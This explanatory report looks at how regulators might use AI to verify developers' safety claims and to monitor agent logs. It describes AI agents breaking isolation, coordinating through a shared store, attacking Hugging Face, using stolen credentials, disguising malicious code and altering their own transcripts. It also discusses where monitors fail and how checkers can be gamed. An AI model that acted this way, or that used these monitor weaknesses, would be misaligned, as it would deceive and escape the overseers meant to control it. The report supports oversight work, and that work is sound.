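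Keeping the checker secret would make it harder to game, but companies are entitled to know what the law requires of them. A regulator could publish the conditions and keep the exact instructions and choice of model secret. It could also strip hidden text from documents and run two different checkers, then have an official read the cases where they disagree.

None of these precautions establishes that a report is true. If a developer claims that outside specialists spent two weeks attacking its safeguards, a checker can confirm that the dates match and that no other page contradicts the claim, but the report would read the same if the specialists had stopped after two days. Inconsistencies used to give investigators a clue that something was wrong, but language models now make them easy to remove. Tao and colleagues expect outside auditors to find inaccuracies harder to detect as polished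 documentation becomes easier to produce.

Officials have to compare some of the report's claims with outside evidence, such as test logs, contracts with the testers or a repeat of the test. A language model could help by listing the factual claims and the record that would confirm each one. If 10 of a report's 200 factual claims were false, officials who checked 20 at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one were false, the chance would be 10%, so officials should always check the few claims on which the decision to release the model depended.

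## How AI could monitor developers continuously

Test logs and access records are good evidence against a false claim in a safety report because computers create them as the work happens. A developer's systems produce far more of these records than officials could read. An AI monitor could go through them as they arrive, so a regulator might learn of a breach within hours instead of waiting for the next safety report or a complaint.

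There seems to be no published trial of a regulator using such a monitor. The most useful evidence comes from a prototype for organisations that run chatbots and from a private investigation of a large incident at OpenAI.

### What to watch, and the access it takes

| What to monitor | A sign of trouble | Access the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | The computing power used passes a legal threshold, or the model learns to cheat on its training tasks | Computing records, training data and tasks, saved versions of the model |
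| Internal use of models | Staff give an untested model wide permissions | A list of all models in use, their permissions, samples of their work |
| Agent logs | An agent goes beyond its task | Complete transcripts with the agent's reasoning, plus the logs of services that agents share |
| Incidents | An internal alarm never becomes an official report | Security alerts, staff reports, the developer's decisions about each one |
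| Changes to safeguards | Someone switches off a filter | The history of every setting, with names and times |

Changes to safeguards are the easiest to monitor. An ordinary program can compare today's settings with yesterday's, and a language model is useful only for judging whether the stated reason for a change makes sense. Training runs are the hardest to monitor because the data and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

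A regulator that monitored only released models would miss incidents involving unreleased ones. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates their misbehaviour, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants developers to track such incidents systematically and to let outside experts run the models involved and analyse the training data.

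### One record, from log to report

Suppose a developer asks a programming agent to speed up some tests. The agent finds a colleague's password in a file and uses it to log in to a server unrelated to the task.

The log should contain every command, its result, the time and the agent's reasoning. A monitor that saw only the agent's final message would learn only that the tests now run faster. A copy of the log should go straight to storage that the agent can't alter.

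A long session can fill hundreds of pages, so a cheap model first summarises it. The summary should quote any command that involved passwords, permissions or outside machines. If it included only that the agent had resolved an access problem, no later check could detect the breach.

A judge model then checks the summary and the quoted commands against written rules, for example that an agent may use only the passwords its user gave it. When it flags a possible violation, it should identify the rule, the place in the log and how serious the matter looks. Another program groups flags that concern the same server, so that reviewers don't get fifty alarms about one incident.

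A reviewer opens the original log at the flagged place. The log may omit a conversation in which the colleague allowed the agent to use the password. If the colleague didn't allow it, the reviewer finds out what the agent did on the server and whether the law requires a report. Any report should include the relevant part of the log so that officials can check the conclusion.

If the developer runs all these steps, they are automated compliance, and the regulator sees only the final output. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to do this work for developers, including monitoring for incidents and disclosing them to regulators. A private auditor might get the flags and a sample of the logs. A regulator that ran the monitor itself would need a constant supply of data, far more than the AI Office has requested so far, and would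 have to protect that data from theft.

### GovLLM, a monitor for chatbots

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes a working monitor called GovLLM. Dussert argues that a one-off audit creates a "compliance fiction", because a chatbot can start breaking the rules when users ask it unexpected things, even if its software hasn't changed. GovLLM therefore scores the chatbot's answers while people are using it.

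The organisation that runs the chatbot chooses criteria, such as data privacy or human oversight, and gives each a weight. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on every criterion, and GovLLM adds up the weighted scores. Each criterion also has a minimum score, so a model that scores 0.4 for privacy when the minimum is 0.6 is excluded, even if its total is high.

In GovLLM, a new model starts in a test zone and enters service only after a person approves it. If its scores later fall below a threshold, GovLLM suspends it until someone re-examines it. When several judges score the same answer and disagree strongly, GovLLM refers the answer to a person instead of averaging the scores.

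To find out whether the judges were any good, Dussert wrote a checklist of four yes-or-no questions for each of five criteria. For transparency, the judge must decide whether the chatbot:

- presented claims as coming from a human expert;
- admitted its limits where they mattered to the user's decision;
- separated facts from estimates;
- advised the user to check sensitive advice with a professional.

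She then prepared 49 examples with the correct answers marked, based partly on decisions and guidance from French authorities. Four small models answered the questions in three different orders.

| Judge model | Original order | Reversed | Mixed | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
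| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

These are poor results for yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would be right half the time. The order of the questions also greatly affected the results on some criteria. Phi-4-mini agreed with the reference answers on data privacy 77.5% of the time in the original order and 52.5% in the mixed order.

Mistral's scores didn't change at all, but about half its answers were wrong, so a stable score can be misleading. Its explanations nearly always matched its scores. Some other judges correctly described a violation in their explanation but marked the answer as compliant. A simple program can catch that contradiction without knowing the right answer, but it can't catch a wrong score when the explanation agrees with it.

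Averaging all four judges gave 61.8%, worse than Phi-4-mini alone. Dussert got 72.6% by assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it, but she chose those judges using the same 49 examples, so the figure is probably too high. Adding five worked examples per criterion to the instructions helped more in some cases, raising Gemma's agreement by 11.8 points, though Qwen gained nothing overall.

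Dussert estimates that, with about ten examples per criterion, the margin of error on a single criterion may be as large as 30 points. Experts have not yet validated the reference answers. She ran everything on a laptop so that no data would leave the building, which limited her to very small models. Larger ones might do much better. The part of GovLLM that matters most for continuous monitoring is meant to detect a gradual decline in service. The software works, but she has not tested it on real use.

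GovLLM also checks chatbot answers one at a time, for the organisation that runs the chatbot. A regulator monitoring a developer would more often need to follow agents through long sessions, sometimes many agents at once.

### How METR read 70,000 messages

The attack on Hugging Face shows how large that task can be. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant them to work in isolation. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR believes they did so mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked.

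Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). This was too much to read in six days, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it.

The investigators ran twelve sweeps, each searching every transcript for one type of behaviour, such as evading security checks or trying to warn a human. Sol listed the relevant entries, explained each and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, went back to the transcripts for context and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with selected passages from the transcripts.

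METR's analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, so analysing a million transcripts the same way would cost $300 million. A regulator could not simply apply METR's method to everything, but routine monitoring should be much cheaper, since most sessions are shorter than these, which METR analysed repeatedly.

METR says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI, but that Sol's judgement was clearly worse than a human researcher's. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that had considered warning a human produced ten hits, but only three to six were real.

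Results also depended on definitions, as they did for the compliance checkers. A narrow search found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering, found about 50%.

Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Sol had also been one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR didn't catch Sol lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

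The investigators were also a bottleneck. Sol's agents wrote more than a thousand pages, and they had no time to read much of the analysis from several sweeps. If the pages had contained a serious finding that Sol did not rank highly, the investigators could easily have missed it.

### Logs with pieces missing

METR could judge how complete its records were only because it had two sets, the messages on the board and the agents' transcripts. An agent must have written each message, so the investigators could pick a random message and look for its author in the transcripts.

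On its second visit, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR traced a sample of messages and concluded that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, estimated that METR had roughly 30% of the activity, and invited it back to study a fuller set. In that set, METR found the author and the exact action for 93 of 100 random messages, and a likely author for six more. It estimates that the final transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

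OpenAI corrected the first selection when METR raised the problem, and may not have meant to hide anything. But an outsider with only the 285 transcripts could not have known how much was missing. A regulator should ask for a second record from a different system, such as network traffic or computing bills. If the bills show 10,000 hours of agent work and the transcripts account for 3,000, officials can ask about the other 7,000 without reading any transcripts.

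Logs are also weak evidence of what an agent did if the agent can change them. METR found that agents had altered some entries in at least 96 of the transcripts. These alterations were small and obvious tests, but an early search for deception had missed them, and METR can't rule out subtler ones.

METR got much of its insight from the agents' written reasoning, in which they often noted that the attack was outside their task. Such reasoning may become less useful if other models turn out like GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI found harder to monitor.

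### When breaches are rare

Misbehaviour was common among the agents METR studied in the Hugging Face attack. But serious breaches may be very rare in everyday use and, if so, even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms.

Take 1,000,000 agent runs, of which 100 contain a breach. The detector catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of compliant runs. It finds 95 breaches and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only 0.9% of its 10,094 flags are right. In general:

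share of flags that are right = πs ÷ (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of runs with a breach, s is the share of breaches the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. In the example, π is 0.0001, one hundredth of f, so false alarms far outnumber real ones.

At ten minutes per flag, a reviewer would need almost 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks, to check all 10,094 flags. Ten minutes is optimistic for the kind of transcript METR had.

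A second detector, as accurate as the first, could check the flagged runs. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it would also flag about 90 of the 95 real breaches but only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. About 47% of the remaining 190 flags would be real breaches, and a reviewer could check them all in a week. However, the two detectors together would miss about 10 breaches, compared with five for the first alone.

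But the second check will often repeat the first one's mistakes. If the developer assigns an agent to test the company's own security, the agent's log will look like a break-in, and any model that reads the log without knowing about the assignment may flag it. The table shows what happens as the second check repeats more of the first one's false alarms. The table keeps the number of confirmed breaches at 90, although checks that tend to agree would also confirm a few more real ones.

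| Share of false alarms the second check repeats | False alarms left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 47% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Shared errors can also hide real breaches. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the malicious code with the harmless description. The first agent had already understated the deception, but the second replied that the first might have overstated the concern.

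Using a model from another company for the second check would probably help, but both models would still read the same log. Giving the two checks different evidence should help more. The first could read the transcript, and the second could look at what happened on the server or at the list of tasks that staff had authorised. The security agent's log would then raise an alarm at the first check, and the second would clear it because the task was on the list.

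Detecting an incident is also easier than detecting every run involved in it. A detector that catches each attacking agent only 20% of the time will usually miss a breach by a single agent. But if 700 agents attack the same company, it should still produce about 140 flags that point to one target, unless some common feature of the attack prevents it from detecting any of them.

The missed breaches are hard to count. After the first check, about 990,000 unflagged runs contain five breaches, and an official who read 1,000 of them at random would have a 0.5% chance of finding any. It is more practical to plant artificial breaches among the runs and count how many the monitor catches, as researchers did with planted faults in models.

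### An inspector that keeps secrets

Developers have good reason not to send a regulator their training methods or full agent logs, because the regulator's staff might leak them and thieves would have another place to steal them from. One proposed solution is to have an AI system read this material and report only its conclusions to the regulator.

O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a version of this idea in which a developer's AI asks a regulator's AI for guidance. Any business information it disclosed would be "stored securely and never read by human regulators", except perhaps if it became relevant in a later dispute. The company in their example asks for advice and wants to be honest. An inspection is harder because a company being inspected may prefer that the inspector find nothing.

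*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, by Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google (2025), describes what such an arrangement would require. It starts from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Cryptography can solve this with mathematical guarantees, but it becomes impractical for a vague question about a large pile of documents. The paper proposes that both parties give their information to a language model they both trust. They must agree beforehand on the model, its exact instructions, and what may go in and come out. The model must retain none of the information afterwards.

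An inspection might check whether a developer repeated its safety tests after the last change to a model. The inspector would read the test logs and answer "yes", "no", "unclear" or "records unreadable". One of four answers carries at most two bits of information, so even a badly behaved inspector could reveal very little at a time. But if someone had rigged the inspector to leak, 128 answers could carry a complete 256-bit encryption key, so the two sides would also have to agree on the number of questions.

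Both the developer and the regulator would need proof that the inspector is running the agreed model with the agreed instructions, because the developer might otherwise substitute a more lenient inspector. The developer would also need proof that the inspector keeps no memory and that nothing leaves except the permitted answer. The regulator would also need to know how often the inspector gets such questions wrong, and that the developer had supplied all the logs unaltered. The scheme protects secrets during the inspection but doesn't ensure that the records are true, so the regulator would still need a second source to compare them with.

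Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the ideal with a model built into its own chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to erase its memory. Trusted execution environments offer a weaker version. These are protected areas of a computer that are meant to keep out even the machine's owner and can prove which software is running. In early 2025 they were often too small for convenient use, and those on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not guarantee that data in memory stayed secret. Attackers have also extracted information from protected areas indirectly, such as by timing calculations.

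Proving which software is running generally requires showing it to both sides, which in practice means using an open model. But a developer with a copy of the inspecting model could privately test and revise its documents until they passed. Keeping the model secret would prevent this but make the proof harder. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge both problems and accept that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, partly because nobody can precisely define the right answer to a question in ordinary language.

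An answer without an explanation is also difficult to dispute. If the inspector answers "no", the developer will want to know which test it counted as missing, but a useful explanation could reveal secrets. The inspector could send the explanation only to the developer, which already knows the secrets. The regulator would get the answer and the right to open the evidence if the developer objects. That would extend O'Keefe and Frazier's exception for disputes to inspections and let an official review the finding before any sanction.

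For now, the idea seems best suited to narrow factual questions where a wrong answer leads only to a follow-up. The AI Office can already demand documents, so it would benefit most when a developer's secrets are so sensitive that officials would rather not hold them.

### Developers that measure themselves

Until outsiders have better access, much of what regulators learn about work inside a developer will come from the developer's own measurements. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, for example, estimates how much of the company's AI research its Claude models "lead". In a September 2026 post, Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

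A regulator might want such an index as an early warning that AI is speeding up its own development. A rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss, but Claude may overrate or underrate its own contribution. If the rating model changed during those six months, part of the rise could come from that change. An auditor could check for both problems without much work by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and by having one fixed model rate both the February and August tasks.

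Embedded evaluators could do this kind of checking regularly. Anthropic and OpenAI have both voluntarily committed to taking them in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made its commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September 2026, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

METR's six days at OpenAI are the closest precedent and a fairly encouraging one. OpenAI supplied more data when METR asked, let its researchers answer questions and raised the limits on how fast METR could use Sol. METR received free computing but no other payment. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

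OpenAI nevertheless set the dates that METR could investigate and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down, or search OpenAI's systems directly. The agreement also excluded three questions that a regulator would probably want to ask first: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

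METR also admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An embedded evaluator who hopes to stay for years would feel that pressure more strongly. A regulator could reduce it by making access a legal duty, so that evaluators no longer depended on the developer's goodwill to stay.

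## Whose models the regulator uses

METR used OpenAI's own model to read most of its 1,300 transcripts, and OpenAI supplied the computing for free. Regulators that automate their work may also come to rely on the companies they supervise, because those companies own the strongest models. A company could disrupt an investigation without bad intent, for example by retiring a model or tightening a safety filter. Regulators could instead use models they control, but those are usually weaker. Any model they choose may make the same mistakes as the model under test. A developer that learns what the tests contain can also train its model to pass them.

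### What the supplier controls

Customers of a "closed" model never receive its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They send requests to servers the developer controls, so the developer sets the price, decides how long each version stays available and can refuse any request.

Refusals have already disrupted research. Slater and colleagues began their Petri study with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, but it refused so often that they replaced it with three open models, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3. A cybersecurity filter blocked some of GPT-5.6 Sol's work as an auditor, and the team decided not to test that model as a target because they expected high costs and many refusals. Researchers can reasonably make that choice, but a regulator couldn't exempt a company because its model was expensive to test and often refused requests.

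Such filters have a sensible purpose, since a request to invent a hacking test looks much like a request for help with hacking. But they are most likely to block work on the dangerous subjects that a regulator most needs to test.

When the supplier updates a judge model, officials could check whether its scoring has shifted by running a few hundred transcripts with known scores through the new version. But they couldn't bring back the old version, so if a company disputed a finding two years later, there might be no way to repeat the test.

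Analysis on the scale of METR's is also expensive, and a regulator that accepted free computing for it would depend on the goodwill of a company it might have to fine.

Using a developer's model also puts confidentiality at risk. If officials use it to read another developer's training records, those records may pass through a competitor's servers. If they use it to examine the developer that made it, that developer might learn from the requests what the officials are looking for. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or read the requests, but officials would have trouble checking that the developer complied.

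### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from several companies would make a regulator less dependent on any one of them. It would also make the results more accurate if the models made different mistakes, since a second check adds little when it repeats the errors of the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, errors matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

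Some of this agreement may arise simply because certain wrong answers look plausible. Whatever the cause, a regulator's second judge would miss the problem.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found no public statement of any connection between them. A regulator that compared the two models' answers to find mistakes would have missed almost all of the mistakes they shared.

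Shared errors also distort a judge's scores. When Kim's team used a judge's own answers as the key for grading other models, the judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it had erred.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this effect with a measure of similarity called CAPA:

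κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The formula resembles Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, κₚ is about 0.46. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

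Nine judge models then marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because better models also tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 41% and Llama scored 51%.

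In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even when they came from different developers. They couldn't establish that similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

Newer studies mostly confirm that models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges whether one sentence followed from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check product labels for online shops. All three estimated how many independent judges a panel was worth:

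effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The same correction applies to repeated runs of a test scenario.

| Study | Panel | Error correlation (ρ) | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
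| Hossain and colleagues | Those six and five small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and instructions | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Adding judges of the same kind helps a regulator less and less, because the effective number of judges can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. For a panel with a correlation (ρ) of 0.56, the limit is 1.8.

Unanimous verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than they look. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The panel also did no better than its best member on any of his three main datasets. People often disagree on these tasks, so some of the "errors" may have been defensible. However, the panel in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge, so panels can be worthwhile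 even when their members are far from independent.

Adding small open models doubled the effective size of Hossain's panel because their errors had little in common with those of the leading models. But the small models were also much less accurate, and independent judges are only useful if they are reasonably accurate. On general questions, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the first three models alone. On 300 safety questions, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

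Ignoring the correlation can also lead a regulator to false findings when it ranks two developers. When Hossain's team counted each judge's vote as separate evidence, up to 28% of comparisons showed a statistically significant difference that disappeared once the team allowed for the judges' shared errors.

The results are less consistent for particular pairs of models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while most of the other models' errors correlated with each other at around 0.9. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Forecasting probably exaggerates the similarity, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Inferred Generative-Process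 Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate diversity and recommends measuring how the models behave. A regulator could do this by testing models on cases its experts have already decided and checking which models misjudge the same ones.

### When the examiner is weaker than the target

A regulator can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. The best of these models trail the best closed ones by several months:

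| Estimate | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average since January |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The latest figure, for GLM-5.3, comes from *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap in general capability to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that the cyber gap had narrowed since most of 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. The two cyber estimates used different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

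Open models may be further behind than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also cautions that faulty hosting may have made some open models look worse than they are in the private results. Regulators may also have to examine models that developers haven't released, such as the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

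A weaker model can still be a good enough examiner when checking work is easier than doing it. It can test whether a program works by running it, or compare an agent's actions with a list of permissions, even if it couldn't have done the agent's job. The examiner may also have information that the target lacks. For example, an examiner that hid a password in a file can go straight to the relevant part of the log. UK AISI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way to audit an early version of the newer Opus 4.5.

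When a model is used to test other models, having weaker safeguards can matter as much as being more capable. The Petri study used GPT-5.6 Sol for its capability and Grok 4.5 for its weaker safeguards, and Grok 4.5 usually provoked more cheating.

A weak model is a poor examiner when recognising a fault takes the same skill as committing it. If a target hides a subtle error in a research program, an examiner that couldn't have written the program may not notice. It also can't easily tell whether a target has failed a hard task or only pretended to fail.

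Officials can correct some of an AI judge's errors by checking its work against human labels, but the judge then saves less work than a regulator might hope. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model under test, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of trusted human labels needed by more than half. If officials would need 1,000 expert labels to measure a violation rate without an AI judge, they would still need at least 500 with such a judge.

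### Secret tests and fair notice

A developer that has a regulator's test can train its model on the questions, or on thousands of similar ones. Such training is welcome if the model learns to behave safely in general, but it defeats the test if the model learns only to recognise and answer that kind of question.

Secrecy makes such training harder, but companies still need fair notice of what the law requires, as they do with a compliance checker. Outside experts also can't find mistakes in a test they haven't seen, and a regulator with secret tests could favour one company without anyone noticing.

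*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes an unusually specific Chinese standard that requires developers of generative AI services to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. Because of the second limit, a developer can't pass by training its model to refuse everything. But developers are responsible for preparing the questions, so they could choose easy ones.

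A regulator could publish the subjects, the pass marks and some example questions, but write the real questions itself and keep them secret. It could then compare a model's results on the two sets. Suppose a model refuses 98% of 500 published harmful questions but only 88% of 500 secret ones. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points, so a 10-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The secret questions might be harder, which officials could check by giving both sets to a model whose training ended before the examples were published.

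Keeping questions secret is difficult when a model runs on its developer's servers, because testing it means sending the questions there. According to *How far behind are open models?*, METR, Epoch AI and the people behind the WeirdML benchmark use outside hosting companies to protect their private questions when they test open Chinese models. A regulator can't do the same with a closed model unless the developer agrees to place a copy in a secure environment or the law compels it to. Otherwise, officials should assume that the developer may have seen every question after the first use and write new ones for the next round. They would also need to keep each round about equally difficult, or a company tested in June might face a harder exam than one tested in March.

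### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several commercial suppliers | One company's refusal doesn't stop the work | The strongest models share many errors |
| Open-weight models on public computers | Versions stay fixed and documents stay in-house | The models are weaker, and developers can practise on the same ones |
| Privileged government access to closed models | Officials get strong models with fewer refusals | The supplier still has to cooperate |
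| Rotating private tests | Developers can't easily train for the exact questions | New tests cost money and are hard to compare with old ones |
| Licensed private regulators | Private investment pays for better tools | They may compete to be lenient |

Open-weight models solve most of the problems of supplier control. Their makers can't withdraw or change a copy that a regulator already has, and The Decoder reports that they are much cheaper to run than closed models. It also reports that users can easily bypass their safeguards. That endangers the public, but it helps auditors when their work resembles an attack. Open-weight models also have practical limits. For example, two transcripts in the Petri study were too long for one of them, MiniMax M2.5, to read.

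Owning a copy of a model doesn't guarantee neutrality either. The three replacement judges in that study all came from Chinese companies, which a regulator could also end up supervising. Any bias in the weights would remain after the download, and officials might not find it, since even the best tool in *AuditBench* often missed planted behaviours.

Privileged access to developers' models would suit the hardest tests. UK AISI has already tested models with the developers' misuse filters switched off. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, but probably doesn't entitle the Commission to use Anthropic's model to examine OpenAI's. The Commission would need a contract or a new law for that, ideally with a guarantee that the version it used would stay available until any dispute was over.

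These remedies work better together. Officials could use an open-weight model for confidential documents and routine checks, and closed models for difficult judgements, preferably ones not made by the company under examination. That would also combine strong and weak judges, the mix with the least overlap in errors in Hossain's experiments.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic first published a proposal for a larger change in 2019. They want governments to decide what regulation has to achieve and to license private organisations to work out how. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that write their own rules aren't accountable to the public.

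Each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed private regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and check whether each private regulator achieved them. The private regulators would compete on price and efficiency. Unlike ordinary auditors, they could impose requirements and collect fines. Their authority to do so would come from both the government and their contracts with developers.

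Hadfield and Clark expect much of this work to be automated, and think competition is the best way to get investors to fund the tools. A private regulator of banks might continually sample transactions and check how the bank's AI systems perform. A private regulator of self-driving cars might use machine learning to find dangerous patterns in data from the vehicles, and perhaps even change the cars' software. For general-purpose models, they imagine companies that specialise in adversarial testing, using tools such as models trained to write strings of apparent nonsense that get past a chatbot's safeguards.

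In the example of biological weapons, a government would announce a date by which every developer of a leading model must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would then decide which companies' methods justified high confidence that a model didn't help people make such weapons. The experts would start with a broad principle and add more precise requirements as they learned from the results.

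Hadfield and Clark doubt that public bodies could build tools as good as these, because government engineers have less incentive and support to innovate. UK AISI is a partial counterexample. It released Transect and built a more realistic testing system, though that system extended Anthropic's Petri.

Critics of private regulation fear that if developers can choose their regulator, regulators will compete for their business by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark take this concern seriously and cite two past failures. Credit rating agencies, which faced no formal government oversight and little liability for their mistakes, failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation authority relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to supervise it properly.

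Hadfield and Clark reply that leniency is profitable only if the government fails to punish it. A government that measures results and is willing to revoke licences can make it unprofitable. Competitors would have a reason to report a rival that cheated, and officials would have to watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Developers' fees would also cover part of the cost. Hadfield and Clark concede that none of this can make up for a government that doesn't want to regulate, and that officials would still need technical expertise.

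This answer is reasonable for an industry with many companies and visible accidents, but much less convincing for the most capable AI models. The Commission's first letters went to just over 30 companies, so a layer of five or ten private regulators would save little supervisory work. Only a few of those companies build the strongest models, and Hadfield and Clark themselves say that two or three customers can't sustain a competitive market. A government also can't wait to see how many biological attacks occur before deciding that a testing company was too lenient. It has to judge the quality of the tests in advance, so it still faces the technical problem that the market was meant to solve.

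Private regulators might also depend on the same few suppliers as a public one. If five of them used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to examine models, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than five independent opinions. A government could require them to use different models as a condition of their licences. Clark's employer would be one of the companies required to hire such a regulator, and could also sell it models.

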